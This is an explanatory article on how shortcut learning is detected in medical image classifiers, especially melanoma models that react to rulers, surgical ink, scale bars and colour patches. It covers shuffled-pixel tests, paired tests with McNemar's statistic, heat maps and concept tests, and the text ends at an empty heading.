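Shuffling an image's pixels also removes the visible disease. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, did this with X-rays and CT scans, and did something similar with heart tracings, lung sounds and written hospital notes. A shuffled X-ray looks like noise, but it has the same number of pixels at each brightness as the original. A network trained on such images can learn only from the overall mix of brightness, which depends on the scanner and its settings as well as on the patient.

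The researchers assume that whatever a network learns from shuffled data will not work at another hospital. They therefore subtract it from the ordinary test result to estimate performance elsewhere:

estimated outside AUC = ordinary AUC − (shuffled AUC − 0.5).

For chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from a Boston hospital, the ordinary AUC was 0.85 and the shuffled AUC was 0.63. The formula gives 0.72 (0.73 with unrounded inputs), and the network's actual AUC on CheXpert, Stanford's chest X-ray collection, was 0.73. In other tests, the formula's results matched the actual AUCs less closely.

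| Training data | Ordinary AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimate | Actual outside AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans, interstitial lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart tracings | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Across all the datasets, the ordinary AUC was on average 0.20 too high and the estimate 0.04 too low. Some estimates were too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel in that average. Ignoring direction, the typical error is about 0.05. For CheXpert, the ordinary AUC was closer to the truth than the estimate, and for heart tracings the estimate was 0.18 too low.

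The assumption behind the formula held up fairly well. Ong Ly and colleagues took the networks they had trained on shuffled data and tested them on shuffled data from other hospitals, where the average AUC was only 0.52. Combining two hospitals' chest X-rays did not remove the problem, as the shuffled AUC for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert together was 0.61, perhaps because the network learned each hospital's cues separately.

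None of the datasets contained skin images, and the method would need care with them. Colour is one sign of melanoma, and shuffling keeps most of the information about how much of each colour a photograph contains. The formula would then count a genuine sign as a shortcut and give too low an estimate. The estimate could also be too high, because shuffling removes any cue that changes the arrangement of pixels but not the mix of brightness.

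### Labels the image should not reveal

A developer can also leave the images intact and train a network to predict, instead of the diagnosis, a fact that the images should not show. In 2024, Hill and colleagues used knee X-rays to predict facts about patients that a knee is unlikely to show, including their diet. Such a network presumably relies on something that accompanies diet in the dataset, such as the clinic, the X-ray machine or the patient's build. A successful prediction is a warning that the images contain more information about patients and their care than a doctor would see in them. It doesn't identify the cue or establish that the cue also predicts the disease, so the developer still has to compare the suspected cues with the diagnosis.

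For models that answer written questions about medical images, the hidden-lesion test should be adapted to remove the whole image. Suppose each question has four possible answers, so guessing is right 25% of the time. If a model scores 60% with the images and 50% without them, it can achieve most of its improvement over guessing without seeing an image. Some of that improvement may be legitimate, since a question may mention the patient's age and symptoms, which make some diagnoses more likely. The rest may come from the way the questions were written, for example if the correct answer tends to be the longest. In either case, the 60% score is a poor measure of how well the model reads images.

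### Cues that go unused and cues that go unnoticed

Lesion size predicts the diagnosis but may add little to a model's performance. Size alone gave an AUC of 0.72. Bolelli and colleagues cropped or padded their images so that every lesion filled 80% of the frame, and trained new networks on them. The AUC on ISIC images went from 0.967 to 0.972 for one network and from 0.957 to 0.955 for the other, so the networks did about as well without size. The networks trained on the original images may still have used it, since the two sets of networks were trained separately.

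The hidden-lesion test has the same limitation, because it requires training a new network on altered images. A network trained with the lesions hidden may learn to use faint differences in the surrounding skin that a network trained on full images would not use. The AUC of 0.71 in Bissoto's experiment therefore does not measure how much of an ordinary classifier's performance comes from shortcuts.

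Artefact counts miss any cue that is not on the list, and covering the lesion can miss ink or gel bubbles on top of it because they are covered too. *Mask of Truth* compares masking tests on chest X-rays and on photographs of the back of the eye, which the networks used to detect glaucoma. The AUCs gave strong evidence of shortcut learning in the X-rays but no sign of it in the eye photographs. The glaucoma networks could still have learned a shortcut, because a network may look at the correct region and use the wrong feature within it.

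A low AUC can also mean that the developer trained the test network badly. Ong Ly and colleagues point out that someone could fail to tune the network properly and then claim that the dataset has no bias. One safeguard is to add a known artificial cue, such as a small coloured square on 28% of the malignant images and 19% of the benign ones, and check that the test network detects it. If the network misses the square, it may have missed other cues too.

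## Changing one feature of an image and measuring the model's response

Researchers use a paired test to find out whether a trained model uses a cue in its dataset, such as a ruler. They compare the model's outputs on two versions of the same case that differ only in that cue.

Comparing ordinary photographs with and without rulers gives weaker evidence than a paired test, because the lesions differ too. Suppose a model classifies 30% of benign moles as malignant when a ruler lies beside them and 10% when there is none. The model may be responding to the ruler, but if doctors measure the moles that worry them, the measured moles probably look more like melanomas, and even a model that ignored rulers would misclassify them more often. A paired test uses the same mole with and without a ruler, so the mole's appearance cannot explain a difference in the output.

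### Running a paired test

The developer first chooses a cue, preferably one found to be associated with the diagnosis in the dataset, and decides what form it will take. A ruler, for example, could be a paper strip, a plastic scale or a line that camera software draws on the image, and a model may respond differently to each.

The next step is to make two versions of every case, one with the cue and one without it. Photographing each lesion twice gives realistic images, but the lighting and framing may change between shots. Adding or removing the cue digitally keeps the rest of the image the same, though the edit may look artificial.

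The developer also fixes the decision threshold before seeing any results, ideally at the value the product will use. A developer who chose it afterwards could pick one that few cases cross. The developer then counts the decisions that changed in each direction, separately for benign and malignant cases.

In this invented example, a developer tests 200 benign lesions:

| | Malignant with ruler | Benign with ruler | Total |
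|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant without ruler | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Benign without ruler | 34 | 146 | 180 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The model calls 20 of the 200 benign lesions malignant without a ruler and 50 with one, so the ruler raises the false-alarm rate by 15 percentage points, from 10% to 25%. It changes 38 decisions, 34 to malignant and 4 to benign. The same 15-point rise could have come from 70 changed decisions, if the ruler had switched all 20 of the original false alarms to benign and 50 other lesions to malignant.

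McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, estimates whether such an imbalance could be due to chance. It ignores the 162 lesions whose classification stayed the same, because they contain no information about the direction of the effect. If the ruler pushed decisions towards neither answer, each of the 38 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, and about 19 would go each way. The test statistic is

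(b − c)² / (b + c) = (34 − 4)² / 38 = 23.7,

where b is the number of changes to malignant and c the number of changes to benign. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 23.7 or more roughly once in a million. With only a few changes this approximation is poor, and the developer should calculate the probability exactly, as for coin tosses. Even five changes that all go the same way would not reach the usual 5% level, because five tosses of a fair coin all match about 6% of the time.

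The statistic does not measure the size of the effect. If the same 38 changes had occurred among 20,000 benign lesions, the statistic would still be 23.7, but the false-alarm rate would have risen by only 0.15 points. The developer should therefore report the rise with its uncertainty. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from about 9 to 21 points.

Combining benign and malignant cases in one accuracy figure can hide the effect completely. Suppose the developer also tests 200 malignant lesions, and the model classifies 150 of them as malignant without a ruler in the image and 180 with one. The ruler causes 30 more false alarms but 30 fewer missed cancers, so accuracy on all 400 lesions is 82.5% with or without it.

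Changes in the score are also worth recording. With a threshold of 0.5, a rise from 0.10 to 0.45 is a strong response, but it doesn't change the mole's classification. The harm in practice depends on how often the cue appears. If a clinic puts a ruler beside a quarter of its benign lesions, and those lesions are typical of the rest, the example's 15-point effect adds about 4 points to the clinic's false-alarm rate. The increase would be larger if the clinic measured mostly borderline moles, because their scores are already close to the threshold.

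### Surgical ink and scale bars

Surgeons often mark a suspicious lesion with violet ink before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) compared three sets of images to test whether this ink affects a classifier. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with it, and made the third set by cropping the ink out of the marked images. The classifier was a neural network approved as a medical device for the European market, and its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopy images.

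| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

Among the 107 moles, the specificities correspond to 17 false positives without ink, 58 with ink and 3 after cropping. Winkler and colleagues summarise the effect of the ink as a rise in false positives of "approximately 40%". They mean percentage points, as the rate rose from 15.9% to 54.2%, or by 38.3 points. The number of false positives more than tripled.

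The published totals do not show how many diagnoses changed in each direction, but they limit the possible values of McNemar's statistic. If the ink changed 41 moles to malignant and none to benign, the statistic is 41. If it changed 58 to malignant and all 17 original false alarms to benign, the statistic is about 22, still far above the threshold of 3.84. The sensitivities differ by only one melanoma, so they are very weak evidence of whether ink helps the network detect cancer. The AUC fell much less than the specificity, which suggests that the ink raised most scores together.

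Since the marked and unmarked images were separate photographs, some decisions may have changed for reasons other than ink. Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues, in *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, measured this kind of variation in Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial classifier from the German company FotoFinder. They took 2,744 images of 385 lesions, changing the zoom, rotating the camera or repeating the shot. The predicted class changed in 7.5% of the sequential images. In the ink experiment, the classification changed from benign to malignant for at least 38% of the moles. Ordinary variation between photographs cannot account for that unless the earlier network was far less stable than Moleanalyzer-Pro.

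Specificity was higher on cropped images than on images of unmarked skin, so cropping probably did more than undo the effect of the ink. It also enlarged the lesion within the frame and removed surrounding skin, hair and anything else near the edges. The results for the cropped images therefore cannot be attributed to the removal of ink alone.

The closest published test of the ruler effect came two years later, in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021). Winkler, Sies and colleagues digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers to images of 130 lesions, again 107 moles and 23 melanomas. They ran all 910 images, including the originals, through Moleanalyzer-Pro, which by then had a training set of more than 150,000 images.

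Without a scale bar, the network had a sensitivity of 87.0%, a specificity of 87.9% and an AUC of 0.953. Four of the six bars significantly lowered the specificity, to between 0% and 43.9%. With the worst one, the network classified all 107 harmless moles as malignant. None significantly changed the sensitivity, but two significantly reduced the AUC, one of them to 0.520, which is close to guessing.

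These results are more extreme than those for ink, and raising every score by the same amount would not produce all of them. Sensitivity never exceeded 95.7% with any bar, so with the worst bar the network called every mole malignant but still missed at least one melanoma. It can hardly have been judging the lesions in the normal way. The bars also differed greatly in their effect, so a developer who tested only one of the two harmless designs would have concluded that scale bars were safe.

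The effect is in the same direction as the one the Stanford group described for rulers, but this was a different network, and the bars were drawn over dermoscopy images, whereas a ruler lies on the skin. The experiment also doesn't establish why the network reacted. If these bars appeared more often with melanomas in its training images, it had learned a shortcut, but it may instead have been responding unpredictably to a pattern it had never seen. Someone would have to count the bars in the training images to tell. The explanation for the ink effect is uncertain for the same reason. Winkler and colleagues suggest only that ink "may" have been more common in the network's melanoma training images.

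### Coloured patches beside benign lesions

The association between coloured patches and diagnosis in the training data is known for the experiment in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021), which used 21,804 images from the ISIC archive. Large coloured patches, which the paper describes as colour calibration charts, appeared in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. A network could therefore learn that a patch always means "benign". This error is more dangerous than a ruler effect because it leads to missed cancers.

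Nauta and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard image network, on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest, counting a lesion as malignant if its score was at least 0.4. They removed patches from benign test images by inpainting, in which a second network fills a chosen area with pixels that match the surroundings. They also copied patches from benign images into malignant test images. They discarded the results in which the patch overlapped the lesion, leaving 361 of the 492 malignant test images.

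They then inpainted all the patches in the training set and trained a second classifier on the corrected images. The table gives specificity for benign images and sensitivity for malignant ones.

| Test images | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign, patch removed | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Malignant, no patch | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant, patch added | 19.1% | 51.2% |

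With a patch added to the images, the original classifier missed four in five cancers. Its decision changed in 69.5% of the malignant images. The paper describes this figure as a share of the cancers the classifier had first recognised, but it fits a share of all 361 malignant images. The classifier recognised about 320 cancers before the edit and 69 after it, a loss of about 78%.

Removing patches changed far fewer decisions, about 21%, although it moved the scores of 99.7% of the benign images towards "malignant". Most of these images started with scores near zero, so an average rise of 0.27 did not take them over the threshold. A developer who only removed patches and only looked at decisions would have underestimated how dangerous the cue was.

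An unpaired comparison of the same data can overstate the effect of the patches. The original classifier correctly classified 99.9% of the benign test images with a patch and only 53.7% of those without one, a gap of 46 percentage points. Removing the patches from the first group lowered the classifier's specificity on those images by 21 points. More than half of the gap therefore seems to come from other differences between the images. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the lesions with patches tended to be more obviously benign.

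Retraining reduced the reliance on patches, but the second classifier still changed its decision on a third of the malignant images when a patch was added, although its training images were supposed to contain no patches. Nauta and colleagues think it may have reacted to the patch as something unfamiliar. If so, a large response to an added object does not prove that a model learned to associate that object with a diagnosis.

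The correction may also have introduced a new cue. All the inpainted training images were benign, so the retrained classifier could have learned to associate traces of inpainting with benign lesions. Nauta and colleagues found little evidence of this. However, when they inpainted random areas of test images that had never contained a patch, the retrained classifier's sensitivity fell from 86.8% to 79.3%, while the original's fell from 90.2% to 87.0%. The retrained classifier's specificity also rose, as would happen if it treated inpainting as a weak sign of a benign lesion.

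### Edits that change more than the cue

A paired test can mislead if the edit changes more than the intended feature. If adding a ruler also covers part of a melanoma, a lower score may reflect the missing tissue. Nauta and colleagues checked for this problem in images to which they had added patches. After discarding the obvious overlaps, they filled the areas the patches had covered with artificial skin instead. The large drops in score disappeared, so the patches themselves had caused the drops.

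The random inpainting was a check on the other half of the experiment. If inpainting alone raised the original classifier's scores, they should have risen on images that had no patch to remove. Most scores barely changed, and those that did tended to fall slightly. Many of the large falls occurred where the inpainted area covered part of the lesion. A developer testing rulers could paste a plain strip of the same size and position onto each image. If the model responds as strongly to the strip as to the ruler, its response probably doesn't depend on the tick marks.

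Removing a cue from an image requires guessing what was behind it. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) discuss this problem for dark corners, the black areas that the round lens of a dermoscope can leave at the edges of an image. No photograph shows the skin behind a dark corner, so nobody can check whether inpainting has filled it in correctly, and inpainting may remove important features along with the artefact. Adding dark corners to clean images avoids this problem because the original is available for comparison. Pewton and colleagues made two versions, one with a hard-edged black border and one with a border that blurs into the skin, as in real dermoscopy images. Comparing a model's responses to both versions of the same image would show whether they depend on how artificial the edit looks.

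Some edits change a second medical feature. *PRISM* (2025) describes an image generator that edits medical scans according to written instructions. When the researchers used it to remove an enlarged heart, it also removed the patient's pacemaker, though it kept other devices such as tubes. When they used it to remove fluid around the lungs of a patient who also had an enlarged heart, the pacemaker stayed. The generator had apparently learned to associate pacemakers with enlarged hearts. A classifier that relied only on the pacemaker would respond to the first edit just like one that relied on the heart, so comparing responses to the original and edited images could not show which feature a classifier used.

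### Pairs made by image generators

Generators are still attractive because they can alter features that nobody can cut out and paste, such as the colour pattern within a lesion. Most of the recent ones are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image in many small steps. They can also remove objects. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) tests this on 173 skin images with rulers, 202 chest X-rays with pacemakers and 164 with chest drains. The method restricts the edit to a masked area and penalises differences from the original pixels, which should limit unintended changes. *MedDiME* (2026) presents a newer method, but its evaluation on Stanford's CheXpert X-rays covers only pacemaker removal.

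In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) carried out the most thorough recent check of generated images as a testing tool. They trained a diffusion model on ISIC images with a separate setting for each of seven signs that dermatologists look for, such as irregular pigmentation and visible blood vessels. They made each series of images from the same noise, raising one setting from 0 to 1 and keeping the other six constant. Classifiers are meant to use these signs, so they are not shortcuts, but the problems the researchers encountered would also affect a test of rulers.

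At first, about 80% of the generated images in one check had overall colours outside the range that covers 99% of real photographs. Adjusting the starting noise reduced this to between 7% and 13%. The correction mattered because changing only an image's overall colour shifted the classifiers' logit, the logarithm of the odds of melanoma, by 0.84 to 2.49 on average. A shift of that size multiplies or divides the odds by about 2 to 12.

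The settings also affected one another. Raising the pigmentation setting increased a different sign, a blue-white haze over the lesion, more than twice as much as it increased the measured pigmentation. In real images, blood vessels had the strongest association with the melanoma scores of all six main classifiers, but raising the vessel setting increased the logit by only 0.29 on average. A later analysis suggested that the classifiers did respond to the vessels, but that the same edit weakened other signs of melanoma, which hid part of the response. An imperfect edit can therefore hide a model's reliance on a feature as well as exaggerate it.

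To check whether their test was reliable, Rahman and colleagues applied it to classifiers they had each trained to detect one known sign. At first the test failed. The classifier meant to detect the blue-white haze responded more to the settings for vessels and pigmentation than to the one for haze. The researchers traced the failure to its training images, where the groups with high and low haze scores differed more in blood vessels and in the pigment network, another of the seven signs, than in haze. They then paired training images that differed strongly in one sign and were closely matched on the other six. For the four signs that the generator could control best, the test identified the right one in all 16 new classifiers. A second set of 12 classifiers, with labels from another network, confirmed the result for three of these signs, but there were too few suitable images to check the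 fourth. A developer can make the same check for rulers by training a classifier to depend on them and seeing whether the paired test detects that dependence.

Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled diagnoses, which could teach them nothing real about melanoma. About 13% of the tests on these classifiers still gave a statistically significant rise in the melanoma score. A network with no useful knowledge can respond consistently to an edit, and testing it on more images only makes that response more significant. Similarly, in the ruler example, a value of 23.7 on McNemar's test is strong evidence that the network responds to the ruler, but not that it learned to do so from the association between rulers and melanoma. Comparing the size of its response with that of networks trained on shuffled diagnoses helps to show whether it did.

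By that standard, the result for pigmentation is fairly strong. Raising the setting increased the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC's 2020 images and in all six trained on another public collection, HAM10000. In the ISIC group, it multiplied the odds by about 23 on average. In the six main classifiers, the response was about four times the average for shuffled diagnoses, after adjusting for how widely each network's scores varied. But the generated images were only 128 by 128 pixels, and dermatologists did not judge them. The classifiers also separated generated melanomas from generated benign lesions poorly, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.68, compared with 0.87 to 0.91 on real images. Photographing or pasting in a real ruler is a more direct way to test for a ruler effect.

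### Cues nobody thought to vary

A negative result applies only to the cue that the developer changed. A model that passes a ruler test may still depend on ink or on the colour balance of a particular camera. Even if the ruler test changes no decisions among 200 benign lesions, the true rate of changed decisions could be up to about 1.5%, and other ruler designs could have larger effects.

Two cues can also hide each other's effects. If a photograph contains both a ruler and ink, and either alone is enough to push the score over the threshold, removing only one doesn't change the model's decision. The developer would have to remove both, or start from images that contain neither and add them one at a time.

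Nauta and colleagues note that their method needs a cue that people can identify and outline. But their random inpainting also pointed to a cue they had not planned to test. In a few of the images whose malignancy score dropped sharply, the inpainting had happened to erase ruler markings. A few images are weak evidence, but a developer can use the same approach deliberately by altering random areas outside the lesion, inspecting the images whose scores change most, and running a paired test on whatever those areas contained.

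## What heat maps and concept tests show about a trained model

A paired test needs a suspected cue, such as a ruler. Developers who don't yet suspect one often examine the trained model. Heat maps mark the parts of an image that influenced the output, and concept tests look for a concept such as "ruler" in the network's internal values. Both can suggest cues worth testing, but they can also miss a shortcut or point to a cue the model doesn't use.

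### How heat maps work

The simplest heat map shows the gradient at each pixel, which is the change in the network's output per unit of change in that pixel. If raising a pixel's red value from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the melanoma score from 0.600 to 0.602, the gradient is about 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. The procedure that calculates parameter adjustments in training can also calculate every pixel's gradient in one pass, so the pixels don't have to be changed one by one. Some maps, including the Stanford group's, use the gradient of the loss instead of the output.

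A gradient shows only how the score responds to a small change in the image. If a ruler has pushed the score to 0.999, fading the ruler slightly makes almost no difference, so it looks unimportant on the map even if removing it would lower the score a lot. Integrated Gradients, a common refinement, averages each pixel's gradients over a series of images between a blank baseline and the real photograph, then multiplies the average by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, dark pixels get little credit, which is a serious flaw for melanomas because they are usually darker than the surrounding skin. Expected Gradients reduces the problem by using many real photographs as baselines.

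Grad-CAM, another popular method, uses a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. The layer consists of many small grids, called channels, which respond to different patterns in the image. At each grid position, the map's value is

max(0, Σ Aₖ × gₖ),

where Aₖ is the value of channel k at that position and gₖ is the gradient of the output with respect to that value, which the standard version averages over the whole grid. The sum runs over all channels, and negative totals become zero. The grid is coarse. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last grid in the ResNet-50 network is 7 by 7, so each cell covers about 32 by 32 pixels. Software enlarges the result into a smooth picture, but it cannot reliably separate a lesion from a ruler that touches it.

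### What a map leaves out

A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the network's output, but not which property of that part did. If the map marks the lesion, the network may have used the pigment pattern, the lesion's size in the frame or ink on top of it. Colour balance and lighting affect every pixel, so a map can't locate them.

DeGrave's 2024 dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes an attempt to understand a melanoma classifier using Expected Gradients, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, which replaces blocks of the image with the image's average colour. The heat maps suggested only that the classifier may have focused on the lesion, and even this depended on the method.

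Each map also explains the output for only one image. DeGrave notes that several groups who built COVID-19 classifiers for chest X-rays each published one to three maps. If a ruler influences the output for 10% of images, maps of three randomly chosen images will all miss it 73% of the time. A reviewer would need 29 maps to reduce that chance below 5%, assuming that a map always reveals the ruler when it matters.

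### Explanations of models with a planted shortcut

Researchers who demonstrate that a heat map reveals a shortcut often know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the reviewer doesn't know. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag, adding a striped pattern or blurring the background.

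To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes and measured what share switched to the class that the cue had accompanied in training. They considered a network reliant if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did so for every cue and class.

They then scored how similar the heat maps were to an ideal map that marks only the tag. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. The table gives results for the plain gradient and for Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative signals as it works back through the network.

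| Images and method | Network that relies on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Hands, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hands, Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knees, gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knees, Guided Backprop | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but often marked it almost as clearly when the network did not. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better in the normal network than in the one that relied on the tag. A ruler that stands out on a heat map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. This is also a problem for training methods that penalise a network when its map marks the wrong region. Background blur was even harder to detect, and none of the methods did so reliably.

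A reviewer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one. On such images, the maps from networks that relied on the tag and from normal networks had similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods, and 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backprop. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert the reviewer. On the researchers' own scale, however, most of these maps were only weakly similar. A reviewer could rarely use this difference, because a normal network is seldom available for comparison and a map cannot mark a tag that isn't in the image.

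The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned some participants about possible false cues. Without the warning, people who saw only the classifier's predictions gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4. Those who saw heat maps, concept tests or the most influential training images gave it a median of 3, so the explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject it. With the warning, only the concept-test group rejected it, with a median of 2. The warning also lowered the sound classifier's median rating from 4 to 3, even among people who saw no explanation.

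*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broad conclusion that explanations fail when the cue is unknown. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation in that setting, and its subtitle includes the claim that some "may be effective". But even if an explanation differs measurably between faulty and sound models, a reviewer may still be unable to name the cue from it.

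### How concept tests work

The method behind the concept tests in that experiment is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). It uses activations, the values that a network calculates between the image and the output. To test for rulers, a developer collects images with and without them, records the activations in one layer and fits a flat boundary between the two sets. The direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the ruler images, stands for "ruler". The developer then calculates how the melanoma output changes for a small step in that direction:

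S = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + gₙvₙ,

where v is the direction and g is the gradient of the output with respect to each activation. If S is positive, a step towards "ruler" raises the melanoma output. The TCAV score is the share of images in a class for which S is positive, so it describes the network's behaviour over many images.

A linear probe is a simpler test that uses a small classifier to predict from the network's activations whether the image contains a ruler. Its success shows only that the network encodes the ruler's presence.

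In an invented network with two activations, one follows the irregularity of the lesion's border and the other roughly follows the presence of a ruler. The melanoma output is three times the border activation. A probe can detect rulers from the ruler activation even though that activation has no effect on the output. If the ruler direction is (0, 1), TCAV correctly computes the output's sensitivity to it as S = 3 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0.

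But if rulers usually lie beside lesions with irregular borders in the developer's images, the border activation also helps to separate the two sets, and the fitted direction might be (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 3 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.8, and the test wrongly attributes the border's effect to the ruler.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* gives an example of a probe reading information from a network whether or not the network depends on it. The researchers trained one network to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays in which the patient's sex almost always matched the diagnosis, and another on balanced data. With ResNet-50, a probe predicted sex with an AUC of 0.924 from the first network and 0.909 from the second, although the second did much better on its worst-served group of patients. With another network design, the AUCs were further apart, at 0.877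 and 0.758. A probe's result may therefore change with a network's reliance on a cue, but it is a poor measure of that reliance.

### Separating a shortcut from what accompanies it

ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts) is a 2026 method meant to prevent the error in the ruler-and-border example. The developer supplies images labelled for all the suspected cues and for the diagnosis. ICON estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each label explains after accounting for the others. It first finds combinations of labels and activations that vary together strongly, then divides the explained variation among the labels. Where two labels explain the same variation, ICON assigns that variation to the label with the larger weight. It also reports the share of variation that none of the labels explains.

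*ICON decomposition* tests this on skin images from the 2019 ISIC challenge. The researchers inserted a picture of a microscope lens into 0% to 90% of the melanoma images and trained ten networks, one at each rate. The lens's share of the importance that ICON assigned at the final output rose from about 0% to 43%.

The next experiment examined the network that had never seen the lens in training and so could not have learned to associate it with melanoma. In the test collections, the correlation between the lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while the linear probe gave it up to 12%. Two versions of the concept-direction method also gave it consistently high scores. Another experiment used a timestamp that appeared in no training images but often accompanied the lens in the test collections. ICON's scores again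 stayed below 1%, while those from the standard concept-direction method varied between 0.5% and 11%.

These results support the claim that older concept tests can flag artefacts a model never learned. The artefacts may still have affected the model, because a network can react to an unfamiliar object, as Nauta and colleagues suspected with coloured patches. ICON's rule for shared variation, by contrast, could understate the influence of a real shortcut that closely follows the diagnosis.

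ICON works only for cues that someone has labelled. In simulations, its error levelled off at about 250 labelled images, a manageable number for rulers or ink. It assumes that activations change in proportion to each cue. A large unexplained share can mean this assumption fails or a cue is missing from the list, and ICON cannot distinguish the two.

The researchers recommend following up ICON's results with targeted tests, and did so for a brain-scan classifier meant to identify binge drinkers. ICON attributed more of the variation in the classifier's output to sex than to any other label. The classifier was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the researchers retrained it on a smaller sample in which sex no longer predicted drinking, it was right only 53.3% of the time.

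### Locating a shortcut across many images

OSCAR, the 2025 method from the study of fluid around the lungs, combines heat maps from a whole test set. A developer trains one network to predict a suspected attribute, such as sex, and another on balanced data to predict the disease. OSCAR divides each image into regions and ranks them by average heat-map value, separately for these two networks and the one under review. It then measures how closely the reviewed network's ranking matches the attribute network's, after accounting for the balanced network's ranking.

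In the main chest X-ray experiment, only 50 of 10,000 training images broke the pattern in which women had fluid and men did not. The correlations were 0.90 to 0.92 for ResNet-50 and 0.76 to 0.80 for Inception v3, and they fell towards zero as the researchers added more exceptions. The method can also map the regions that contribute most to the match.

OSCAR summarises a whole test set, so it avoids the problem of unrepresentative examples, but it still identifies locations rather than properties. It also assumes that the same region shows roughly the same thing in every image. This is reasonable for the chest X-rays, faces and brain scans on which the researchers tested it, but they did not test it on skin images. Rulers can lie on any side of a mole, so their contributions could be spread over many regions and disappear from the overall ranking.

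### Asking dermatologists what changed

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) looked for cues without choosing them in advance. For each of five skin classifiers, they trained image generators to alter a real photograph until the classifier scored it as clearly benign or clearly malignant. The generators had to keep the image realistic and similar enough to the original that the original could be approximately reconstructed from it.

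Such a generator may change features that accompany melanoma but don't affect the classifier. To test this, the researchers added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image used to train a generator. The classifier had not been trained on images with the dot. The existing version of the method altered the dot, which could have led a reviewer to conclude that it influenced the classifier. Their revised version didn't change the dot.

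For each classifier, researchers made two versions of 100 dermoscopy images and 92 ordinary photographs, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant, for 960 pairs in all. Two dermatologists described the differences within each pair without knowing which version the classifier had labeled malignant. They used their own words for the first 100 pairs and could then choose from a list built from those answers.

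| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Medical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Usually more malignant | Accepted sign of melanoma |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Accepted sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Varied by classifier | Possible sign of sun damage, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually more benign in dermoscopy, sometimes more malignant in photographs | Doubtful; may indicate where on the body the lesion is |
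| Pinker surrounding skin | Varied by classifier | Probably none; consistent with lighting or camera settings |

For every classifier, the most common difference between images it rated more benign and images it rated more malignant was how dark the lesion was. Darker lesions were usually rated more malignant, but ModelDerm, an academic classifier trained only on ordinary photographs, treated darker lesions in dermoscopy images as more benign. Some classifiers also responded to atypical pigment networks or a blue-white veil, which dermatologists associate with melanoma. The classifiers used much sound medical information, along with features that could mislead them in another clinic.

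One of the five, DeepDerm, is a reproduction of the Stanford classifier, trained on the original data. Rulers were not among the ten differences that the dermatologists noted most often for it. This doesn't rule out that the Stanford classifier used rulers, because the method reveals little about features that are rare in the images examined, and a generator may be poor at adding or removing a ruler. But DeepDerm's parameters are public, so another team could run a paired ruler test on it. The result would be more relevant to the Stanford classifier than tests on unrelated classifiers, although DeepDerm may not weigh every cue as the original did.

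### From a suspected cue to a paired test

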